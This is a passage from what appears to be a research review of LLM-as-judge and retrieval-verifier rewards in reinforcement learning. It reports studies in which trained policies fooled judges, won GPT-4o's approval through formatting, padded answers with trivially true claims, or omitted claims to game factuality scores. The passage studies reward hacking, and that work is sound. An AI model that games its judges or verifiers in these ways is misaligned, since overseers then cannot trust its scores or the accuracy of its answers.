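To compare judges, Wang measured how well each could tell correct answers from wrong ones before training. The measure, called AUC, is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Wang then calculated how much of the available room the false-positive rate had filled during steps 101 to 150:

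depth = (false-positive rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

For the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge, the false-positive rate rose from 0.27 to 0.86, a depth of about 0.8. With the 7B judge, it rose from 0.16 to 0.47, a depth of about 0.37. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies fooled the more skilled judges less deeply. Within each model family, they also fooled the larger judge less deeply. But even the best judge in the study was eventually accepting about half of the wrong answers, more than twice its initial rate.

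A rival explanation is that the judge's advantage over the policy matters more than its skill. The two are hard to separate because replacing a judge with a better one increases both. Wang therefore compared pairings in which the weaker judge had the larger advantage. The 3B judge was 6.3 times the size of the 0.5B policy, while the 7B judge was 4.9 times the size of the 1.5B policy. If advantage mattered more, the 3B judge's false-positive rate should have taken at least as long to rise. Instead, it reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge.

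This is evidence against the rival explanation, but it is not conclusive. With 12 pairings, Wang could not statistically separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the capability gap. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved almost as many problems as the policy did, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than their policies.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied that case at Google DeepMind with much larger models. As a baseline for debate, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics against a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's, which was about 66%, and soon passed it. It peaked at 72.6%, then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Training on the correct answers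 instead reached 77.3% accuracy.

Here the judge's reward was useful for a while, unlike in most of Wang's pairings. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the reward doesn't show when the peak has passed. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the decline came sooner. This earlier decline fits Wang's result, but it fits the rival explanation equally well, because a weaker judge has both less skill and a smaller advantage over the policy.

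### A judge that had the correct answer

None of these judges was given a reference answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026), a blog post, describes a policy that exploited a judge with the correct answer in its prompt. Su was training models to decline questions they could not answer, and tested four models with four mixtures of rewards, for 16 combinations. In 12 of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the correct answers with the policy's answers to questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts.

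In one run, Qwen3-4B was trained only on HotpotQA and showed no unusual change for about 400 steps. Over the next few hundred steps, the share of its answers that GPT-4o marked correct jumped from about 30% to 95%. GPT-4o also graded its answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it had never trained on, and the share marked correct rose just as sharply from about 5%.

Su then checked whether the responses contained the correct answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses at the end of training, but only 6.7% contained the answer. Before training, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%, so the policy had become no more accurate. Text matching can miss paraphrases, but that is unlikely to explain a gap that appeared in only one of the runs. Su doesn't explain why the training curves show 95% rather than 31.3%. The lower figure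 is safer to rely on because the responses in that sample were also checked against the reference answers.

Random variation in the grading was not the cause. GPT-4o graded the same SimpleQA responses five more times and accepted between 32% and 34% each time, and at least 95% of the verdicts were identical in all five rounds. The style of the responses, however, had changed. On HotpotQA, 59% of them had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented section of "key context", compared with at most 13%.

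To test whether the style was responsible, Su had GPT-4o rewrite responses with headings and bullet points without changing the answers, and then graded them again. Su also repeated the rewriting with another OpenAI model.

| Responses from | Question set | Accepted as written | Accepted after GPT-4o's rewrite | Accepted after the other model's rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
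| Untrained Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| The anomalous run | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| The anomalous run | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Responses from the untrained model gained 7 to 15 points. Those from the anomalous run mostly lost a few, as one would expect if they already had the style that the judge favoured, although GPT-4o's rewrite of the SimpleQA responses added 10. Su concludes that formatting raised the judge's approval. However, both rewriting models probably have more factual knowledge than a 4-billion-parameter policy and may have corrected some answers. Su reports no reference matches for the rewritten responses, so the test cannot rule this out.

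A judge like this one is very reliable on ordinary answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o graded 97–99% of answers correctly on four question sets when its prompt included the true answer. When the prompt instead gave a false reference and told GPT-4o to grade by it, the model often followed its own knowledge, and its accuracy fell to about 50% on one set of science questions. Su's references were correct, so this conflict cannot by itself explain the anomalous run. But the result shows that a judge given a reference does more than compare two pieces of text, so other parts of a response could affect its verdict.

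Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that asked only whether the two answers meant the same thing, and has not seen the behaviour in many runs since. The new prompt may have removed the weakness. But the behaviour may also have been a rare event, since 11 other runs had used the old prompt in training without incident and Su does not report repeating the anomalous run.

### From wrong sums to false statements

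A false acceptance influences a GRPO update most when wrong answers are common, as they were at the start of training in all three experiments. They made up 79% of the answers in Zhou's main experiment and between 39% and 67% in Wang's, and GPT-4o initially rejected about three quarters of the HotpotQA answers in Su's. Su's is the only experiment of the three in which factual questions exposed the problem, and its policy gained approval through the way it presented its answers. None of the three shows a policy adopting a falsehood because the judge accepted it as true.

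Arithmetic is also a special case for the judge, because it can check a sum by doing it. Zhou's Qwen3-4B judge solved 93% of the GSM8K problems when working alone, so its false acceptances came from not using an ability it had. A judge cannot work out where an obscure botanist spent the winter. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much accuracy improves when a model keeps trying until a verifier accepts its answer. Verifiers helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions of knowledge, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. This suggests that a judge is less likely to catch a false claim about an obscure subject than a wrong sum.

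In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could state it. A judge may therefore catch some errors on questions it could not have answered. After further training on a changed version of a fact, however, the models gave only the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A judge with this flaw would reward a policy for repeating outdated information. This problem does not arise in arithmetic, where correct answers do not change.

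## False beliefs that the policy and the judge share

A policy and a reference-free judge seem more likely to share a false belief when they come from the same model family, such as two sizes of Qwen2.5. The same developer built both models in much the same way, and their training text probably overlaps heavily, so both can learn the same error from it. The extreme case is using one model as both policy and judge, as Zhou did.

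The danger depends on where the two models' errors fall as well as on how many there are. Imagine 100 questions, each with one popular false answer. The policy gives the false answer half the time on 20 of the questions and never on the other 80. The judge accepts the false answer on 20 questions and rejects it on the rest. If these are the same 20 questions, 10% of the policy's answers are falsehoods that earn a reward. If the judge's 20 questions have nothing to do with the policy's, the two sets will overlap on about four questions, and the figure is 2%. The judge makes the same number of mistakes in both cases. In general:

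average exposure = average frequency × average acceptance rate + covariance of the two

Both rates are measured for each question. The average of their product is the product of their averages, 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, plus their covariance. When the 20 questions coincide, the covariance is 0.08, which brings the total to 0.10. The argument against using a judge from the policy's own model family is that doing so raises the covariance.

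### Eight answers to one question

High exposure doesn't always mean training will make a falsehood more common. Suppose the policy is asked whether Napoleon was unusually short for his time, and the judge accepts the legend that he was and rejects the truth. If two of the eight answers repeat the legend, each has an advantage of 1.62, and training makes the legend more likely. As the legend spreads, its advantage shrinks, but the penalty on each remaining true answer grows, from −0.54 when there are six true answers to −2.47 when there is one. When all eight answers repeat the legend, the group provides no signal, so training neither reinforces nor corrects it. Zhou's version of DPO would stop at the same point, because it needs a rejected answer to pair with an accepted one.

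If all eight answers in a group repeat the falsehood, an accurate judge would give no signal either, since it would reject them all. But when the policy occasionally writes a true answer, the accurate judge would reward it heavily, while the judge that shares the false belief would penalise it just as heavily. Training with the second judge should therefore strengthen the falsehood most while the policy still produces a mix of true and false answers, and preserve it once the policy produces almost only false ones.

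The judge must also reject the truth, or at least accept it less often than the legend. Davidson and colleagues found that retrained models accepted both the old and the new version of a fact. A judge that accepted both the legend and the truth would accept all eight answers, and the policy would not change.

All of this is an inference from how GRPO calculates advantages, not the result of an experiment.

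### How often models make the same mistake

If models made their errors independently, the covariance would be close to zero. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

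The random baseline exaggerates how unusual this agreement is. It assumes that models are equally likely to choose any wrong option, but question writers often include one that looks right. Two models with no training text in common might therefore choose the same wrong option. A judge that makes this mistake will mislead the policy whatever the reason, so the agreement matters for training even if shared data is only part of the cause.

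To see what kinship adds, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression across all pairs of models. The table gives the change in how often two models agree when both are wrong, in percentage points, with the other measured characteristics held constant:

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not measured |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

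On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than having the same developer, so two accurate models from rival companies would be expected to share more of their mistakes than two average models from one company. On Hugging Face, a shared developer or architecture mattered more, and sharing both had a combined effect of 14 points. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

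These labels only roughly indicate common training. The Hugging Face data list the Falcon3 models under the Llama architecture, although Meta did not build them, and outside developers have uploaded many modified versions of Qwen models. Models with unrelated names can also behave alike. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

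Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the team calculated how far agreement exceeds the level expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

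Two independent models that each get half of a set of four-option questions right would both be right on 25% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 8.3%, so their expected agreement is 33.3%. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 60%, their similarity is 0.4. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how confident the models are.

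By this measure, the mistakes of leading models have become more similar as the models have become more capable. A judge from another developer may therefore offer less protection than expected. But more capable models also make fewer mistakes, which limits how many false answers they can share. If two models each miss 40% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, they can share a false answer on up to 24% of all questions. If each misses 20% and they agree on 74% of their joint errors, that maximum falls to about 15%.

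### From shared answers to wrong verdicts

Kim and colleagues also examined what would happen if one model graded others by using its own answers as the key. The judge would then misstate a model's accuracy by this amount:

overstatement = share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer − share that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong

Judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer as the judge, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The second term of the formula explains the understatement, since the judge marks down every correct answer that differs from the one it would have given.

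A reference-free judge usually rates a proposed answer without first committing to its own. Goel and colleagues tested nine such judges on free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

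Across all nine judges, models whose answers resembled the judge's received higher scores than their accuracy justified. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. It was below 0.5 for the four largest judges and at least 0.6 for the other five. The team measured similarity by comparing answers, so the result also covers unrelated models that make the same mistakes. It doesn't show whether the judges accepted false answers they would have given themselves or favored a familiar writing style.

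### When the judge cannot answer the question

Gaps in the judge's own knowledge also matter, whichever model family it comes from. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test, after correcting 15 of GPT-4's reference answers that were wrong or badly reasoned. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then acted as judges.

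Without a reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When GPT-4o had to choose the correct response from two and used its own answer as the reference, its kappa dropped from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it had answered wrongly.

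The experiment also shows how a judge's false belief could affect its verdicts. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' agreement with the experts was 0.69 when the judges saw an expert's reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference that people had deliberately made wrong. Krumdick and colleagues point out that a wrong reference should lead a judge to reject correct responses but should help an incorrect response only if it makes the same error. If a false belief works like a wrong reference, the judge will be too harsh on a policy that answers correctly and too lenient on one that shares the belief, and kinship between the two models would matter mainly for the leniency.

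In Krumdick's tests, a correct reference prevented many of the judges' errors. With an expert's answer in its prompt, the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o without one. But a reference can correct a judge's false belief only if the judge follows the reference over that belief. Lee and colleagues found that judges became unreliable when a false reference contradicted what they believed, and a true reference that contradicts a false belief would create the same kind of conflict. Krumdick's results suggest that judges usually follow the reference, but those results come from finance, mathematics and reasoning questions, not from popular misconceptions.

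### A preference for relatives

A judge may favour answers from models in its own family, whether or not the answers are true. This preference is different from a shared error, and it is hard to measure because one family's answers may in fact be better than another's.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family chose between pairs of answers to 194 open-ended prompts and saw every pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own answers.

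The team measured each judge's favouritism towards its own family by keeping the answers fixed and comparing the judges. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. For Yi's answers, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%, also a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes favouritism with answer quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the set and Yi's the weakest. By that measure, the Qwen judge appeared to favour its family by 16.0 points and the Yi judge appeared to have no preference, at −0.4.

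If the measure ignores answer quality, a finding of no family preference can therefore be as misleading as a finding of a large one. On the pairs where two human annotators agreed on which answer was better, adding their verdict to the statistical model barely changed the corrected estimate of family preference, which went from 0.370 to 0.382. Awuni and colleagues note that Spiliopoulou and colleagues also reported family bias in 2025 after adjusting for answer quality.

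Familiar wording may partly explain the family effect. The judges gave each word in answers from related models about twice the probability that they gave to words in other answers. Controlling for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, although the team cautions that this does not prove a cause. The order of the answers was a much larger source of inconsistency, since swapping it changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

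These verdicts concern which answer is better, not which is true, and a judge's general preference for its own model family might have little effect in GRPO. Suppose a judge adds 0.07 to the score of anything written in its family's style. All eight answers in a group come from the same policy, so all eight get the bonus, the average rises by 0.07 and every advantage stays the same. The preference would affect training if some answers were more typical of the family than others, or if it pushed a borderline answer over an acceptance threshold. This is also an inference, but it suggests that family preference does more harm when comparing different developers' finished models than when training a single policy. A shared false belief does not cancel out, because it raises the scores of only the answers that state it.

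### Do trained errors fool only related judges?

If kinship were the main reason why wrong answers pass, a policy trained against a related judge should have trouble fooling an unrelated one. Zhou tested this by giving Qwen3-4B's answers, from before and after it trained on its own verdicts, to four other judges. The last column below applies Wang's measure of depth, the share of the available room that the false-positive rate has filled, to Zhou's figures:

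| Judge | Relation to the policy | False-positive rate, before → after | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | same model | 65% → 91% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | same family | 59% → 83% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | same family | 57% → 77% | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | different family | 76% → 92% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | different family | 48% → 57% | 0.17 |

The answers had become more convincing to every judge, including the two unrelated ones. Gemma was the most lenient before training, yet its acceptance rate still rose by a larger share of the possible increase than the rates of the larger Qwen judges did. Llama changed least, but it was not a reliable alternative. Its acceptance rate for correct answers fell from 75% to 65%, so by the end it accepted correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. All these figures come from the run with the smallest effect of Zhou's three.

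The same thing happened with the models' roles reversed. When Gemma-3-12B trained on its own verdicts, its false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in the three affected runs. Zhou had Qwen3-4B grade the answers from two of those runs, and Qwen's false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% in one and 64% in the other. In a run where Gemma's false-positive rate had not risen, Qwen's did not rise either.

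Zhou also trained the Qwen policy directly against the Llama judge. After training, the judge's approval rate exceeded the policy's accuracy by 40 points, with a standard deviation of 9 across three runs. When Qwen judged itself on the same 128 questions, the gap was 61 points. The gap was smaller with the unrelated judge, but most of the difference may have existed before training. Applying each judge's error rates on the full test to the policy's accuracy on the 128 questions gives initial gaps of roughly 26 points for Llama and 44 for Qwen. On that estimate, the gap grew by about 14 points under the Llama judge and 17 under the Qwen judge, a difference well within the variation between runs.

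Zhou's coding experiment gives another reason to doubt that model family reliably predicts whether a judge will share the policy's errors. Qwen3-1.7B accepted 45% of its own wrong programs, while the unrelated Gemma-3-12B accepted 60% of them and the larger Qwen3-8B only 26%. The judge's instructions also mattered. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the program it rated highest out of 16, its approval rate was 11 percentage points below the true success rate under a strict grading prompt and 72 points above it under a more lenient one.

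### Judges of similar accuracy

In Wang's GRPO experiments, both policies were Qwen2.5 models, yet among the judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the smaller policy fooled the Qwen judge least. The depth was 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for OLMo-2-7B. This doesn't refute the argument from kinship, because the Qwen judge was also the best at telling correct answers from wrong ones before training, with an AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.842 and 0.829 for the other two. That skill could have hidden a disadvantage of being related to the policy.

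Wang's other results allow a fairer comparison, because several judges from different families started with similar AUCs. Within each group below, the starting false-positive rates were also within two percentage points of one another:

| Policy | Judge | AUC before training | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.85 |
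| | | | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.99 |
| | | | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | 0.98 |

In every group, the policy fooled the Llama judge less deeply than the Qwen judges. It fooled the OLMo judges about as deeply as Qwen judges of similar accuracy, though OLMo is no more closely related to the policy than Llama is. The Llama judges therefore seem to be harder to fool for some reason other than kinship, so the gap between Qwen and Llama alone is not good evidence that kinship makes a judge easier to fool. Llama also changed least in Zhou's table, while the equally unrelated Gemma changed about as much as the Qwen judges. This evidence is only suggestive, because Wang did not design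 these pairings to test kinship and the judges in each group differ in size.

Some of the errors appear to be specific to the judge that rewarded them. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges and had Llama-3.2-3B grade them. Answers from the two policies trained against the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, with depths of 0.05 and −0.18. Answers from training against the two larger Qwen judges fooled it somewhat more, with depths between 0.07 and 0.36. This may be because the errors that get past a more skilled judge also get past other judges, but Wang tested only one outside judge, so the difference could instead be due to peculiarities of Llama.

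None of these studies varied kinship while holding the judge's accuracy fixed. A suitable experiment would train policies from two families, A and B, against judges from both and measure how deeply each policy fools each judge:

kinship effect = ½ × [ (A fools A + B fools B) − (A fools B + B fools A) ]

Each policy and each judge appears once on each side of the subtraction, so a generally weak judge or a generally persuasive policy would not distort the result. Awuni and colleagues used the same principle when they compared judges on fixed answers. Zhou's experiments with Qwen and Gemma are close to this design, but in both, the judge related to the policy also supplied the reward, so its larger error could come from either the relationship or the training.

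The questions would also have to be factual. Zhou's cross-family tests used mathematics and code, and Wang's used mathematics. Wrong answers in these subjects usually come from a faulty plan or a miscalculation rather than from a falsehood in the training text. Using a policy and judge from the same model family could make little difference to those errors and still matter for a false claim that appears many times in both models' training text.

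## Claims the judge cannot refute

When a retrieval-based verifier looks up a claim, such as that a botanist spent a winter in Trieste, it may find a page that confirms the claim, a page that contradicts it, or no conclusive evidence. Developers have to decide in advance how the reward treats inconclusive cases. Their choice affects which answers training favours, and so which weaknesses a policy can exploit.

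### Scoring a claim without evidence

Suppose answers A and B are biographies with eight claims each. The evidence supports seven of the claims in A and contradicts one. It supports two of the claims in B and neither supports nor contradicts the other six.

| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 7/8 = 0.875 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Share of claims not contradicted | 7/8 = 0.875 | 8/8 = 1 |
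| Share supported, ignoring claims the evidence leaves open | 7/8 = 0.875 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Average of +1 for supported, 0 for open and −1.5 for contradicted | 5.5/8 = 0.69 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 1 if no contradiction found, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

If both answers appeared in one GRPO group, rewarding the share of supported claims would move the policy towards A, while rewarding the absence of contradictions would move it towards B. Neither reward is clearly right, because B's six unverified claims could be made up or could be facts that the search missed.

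VeriScore measures the share of claims that are supported, so a true claim that the search fails to confirm lowers the score as much as a false one. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, estimated how often this happens. Two members of the team labelled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, so about a third of the rejected claims did have support. The team balanced the sample between accepted and rejected claims, so these rates are a poor guide to VeriScore's overall accuracy on ordinary answers.

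The verdict also depends on which sources the verifier uses. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. For an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average share of supported claims fell from 35% with web search to 14% with Wikipedia.

*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which one checker for medical answers labelled 97–99% of claims neutral, meaning that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. Neutral claims added nothing to the reward, so the checker gave the policy almost nothing to learn from. Part of the cause was that the system cut the retrieved evidence to 256 tokens (word pieces), which left only a sentence or two of each passage. With 768 tokens, the same checker found support for 36% of claims. When GPT-4o-mini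 judged answers from a policy trained with the faulty checker, it found support for 80% of claims.

### Gaining reward without knowing more

A policy that writes about the botanist can raise its score in several ways without learning anything about her:

- **Falsehoods that escape checking.** It invents the winter in Trieste, and no document contradicts it.
- **Vagueness.** It writes that she "travelled widely in Europe", which is harder to refute than a city and a year.
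- **Omission.** It leaves out her date of birth because it might get the date wrong.
- **Padding.** It adds that botanists study plants, which any search will confirm.

Researchers call all of these reward hacking, but only the first puts false statements into the answer. The developer may even want omission, if the policy drops guesses and keeps claims it reliably gets right.

The scoring rule determines whether a policy model gains by inventing claims that the judge cannot refute. When the reward is the share of claims supported, an invention that no document confirms lowers the score, while dropping doubtful claims or adding obvious ones raises it. When the reward is the share of claims not contradicted, an invention that the judge cannot refute raises the score as much as a true statement does. When a single contradiction forfeits the whole reward, adding such an invention leaves the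 reward unchanged, so inventing helps only when it replaces a claim that the evidence might contradict.

### Padding under claim-counting rewards

The factuality reward that Chen and colleagues at Meta designed has three parts. If an answer contains T claims and the verifier supports S of them, then:

reward = S / (1 + T) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference response, otherwise 0)

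An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The first term measures precision, the second rewards detail and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims, but it also favours longer answers. If the verifier supports every claim, an answer with 5 claims scores 5/6 = 0.833 on the first term and one with 20 scores 20/21 = 0.952. The difference, 0.119, is more than the relevance term can add in the team's main model, where μ is 0.1.

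Padding helps the policy much more when it knows little about the subject. An extra claim raises the expected value of the first term whenever the chance that the verifier supports it exceeds the term's current value. The untrained Llama model in Amatya's study averaged 27.6 claims per biography, 12.0 of them supported, which gives a first term of 12.0/28.6 = 0.42. Adding ten obvious truths about the subject's profession would raise this to 22.0/38.6 = 0.57 without telling the reader anything more about the person.

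Chen and colleagues expected a policy trained for precision to write less, because an answer containing only one safe fact has perfect precision. When they trained their model to imitate its own most precise answers, it did write fewer supported claims, dropping from 23.5 per answer to 17.5. But under online reinforcement learning it wrote more supported claims, even when the reward measured only precision. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

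| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

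Rewarding precision and detail together produced the best answers by the verifier's count, but GPT-4o preferred them least. The team found that these answers included general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Rewarding precision and relevance instead brought GPT-4o's preference above 50% with little loss of precision. The preference fell below 50% again when the reward combined all three terms with the larger weight on detail, and the main model's reward gives detail no weight.

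In every version, the trained policy wrote fewer unsupported claims than the untrained one, so this experiment is evidence that the policy padded its answers, not that it invented more. The final evaluation used VeriScore's original models instead of the Llama model that supplied the training reward, so overfitting to one verifier is a less likely explanation. But both verifiers follow the same procedure, so a false claim supported by a misleading web page could pass both, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

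Amatya and colleagues, who call this method FactGRPO, tested the reward on individual answers and found that biographies earned higher rewards when they contained more filler, which they define as supported claims that are irrelevant to the question. When their policy was asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, its answer consisted of a statement that it had no information about him and an explanation of what garden designers do. The reward's precision term for this answer was 0.93, about what 13 supported claims out of 13 would give, and its relevance term was zero. When the policy was asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, its answer was about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and still scored 0.67 for precision.

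VeriScore also credits padding other than irrelevant facts. In a biography from another method in the study, it counted two almost identical statements that a woman was a community leader as separate supported claims. In a musician's biography, it accepted bare song titles as claims.

These examples show that the reward favours filler, but not that training made filler more common. With training, the average number of filler claims (all supported claims minus the relevant ones) fell from 1.4 to 1.1 per biography and rose slightly, from 4.0 to 4.4, on more general questions. Filler appeared in 36% of the trained policy's biographies, at the bottom of the 36–46% range for the methods that wrote long answers. These figures may be too high, because human labellers confirmed only 55% of the labels marking a claim as irrelevant.

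The training run was also too short to show which shortcut the policy would learn in a longer one. It lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The policy hardly learned to raise its reward, which averaged 0.704 in the first 80 steps and 0.718 in the last 80. Meta's results are better evidence, because its policies did raise their scores and GPT-4o's preference fell when relevance was not rewarded.

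Evidence of vagueness is weaker. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), a separate team from the one at Meta, used VeriScore as a reward for Qwen3-8B. The share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness graded by a language model, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The team found that the policy had moved towards broad, trivially true statements and gave examples, but did not count such statements, so it is unknown how much of the decline vagueness explains.

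### Leaving claims out

Chen, Asai and colleagues mainly propose a reward of 1 or 0 for the whole answer. A verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the answer contradicts any of eight retrieved passages. The paper defines a correct answer as one whose information is all supported by evidence, but the verifier is instructed to give a 1 even to an answer with information that is "NOT in the document", as long as nothing contradicts it. Answer B in the earlier example would therefore score 1, and so would the answer that mentions the winter in Trieste.

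A policy could exploit this rule by filling its biographies with inventions that nobody can check, but Qwen3-8B made fewer claims after training. Its average fell from 30.0 claims per biography to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Claims not counted as correct therefore fell from 21.2 per biography to 5.0.

This result is more convincing because the evaluation used a stricter rule than the reward did. GPT-4.1 extracted the claims, and GPT-4.1-mini checked whether retrieved evidence supported each one. Unsupported claims counted as incorrect, so a large shift towards invented claims that cannot be checked would have raised the error rate.

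The way the reward is calculated suggests why the policy learned to omit claims rather than invent them. Suppose the verifier has a 5% chance of contradicting any given claim, independently of the others. An answer with 30 claims then passes with a probability of 0.95³⁰, or 21%, and one with 14 claims passes 49% of the time. Extra claims earn no bonus, so each one only adds risk. Omitting a claim is safe on every question, but inventing one is not, because the policy cannot see the documents the search returns and so does not know which inventions they will contradict.

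The effect of a scoring rule depends on how it combines claims into a score as well as on how it treats claims without evidence. In another experiment, Chen, Asai and colleagues still did not penalize claims without evidence, but rewarded the share of claims that were not contradicted. Under this rule, adding harmless claims to an answer that contains an error raises its score. An answer with one contradicted claim out of eight scores 0.875, and adding twelve harmless claims raises the score to 19/20 = 0.95. The policy exploited this by adding true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. The other rule also forgave claims without evidence, but it led to shorter answers.

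The policy can also omit too much, because an answer gets full marks if it contains nothing to contradict or admits ignorance. When the team set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to 0.001, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers. Raising the penalty to 0.003 prevented this, but the team used the lower setting for its main 8-billion-parameter model, so the safe value evidently varies between runs. The team also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%, which would have excluded the worst results of longer training.

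This experiment also made invention unusually risky. To collect evidence, the team searched the web for the text of an existing answer to each question and discarded questions with fewer than three documents. The policy therefore trained on well-documented subjects. On obscure subjects, a verifier would contradict fewer invented claims, so training mostly on such questions would discourage invention less, though no experiment here tests this.

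The verifier and the policy both came from the Qwen3 family, which evidently did not prevent a large improvement. The team did not try an unrelated verifier, so the result does not show how much using the same family limited the improvement.

Precision alone can make a model that omits claims look knowledgeable. FAITH, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, had the highest precision on biographies, at 37%, but its answers contained an average of 0.4 supported claims because most were only a few words long. The reward probably did not cause this brevity, since the policy's biographies had already shrunk from 274 words to 3 during earlier training on short answers.

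### When the policy controls the evidence

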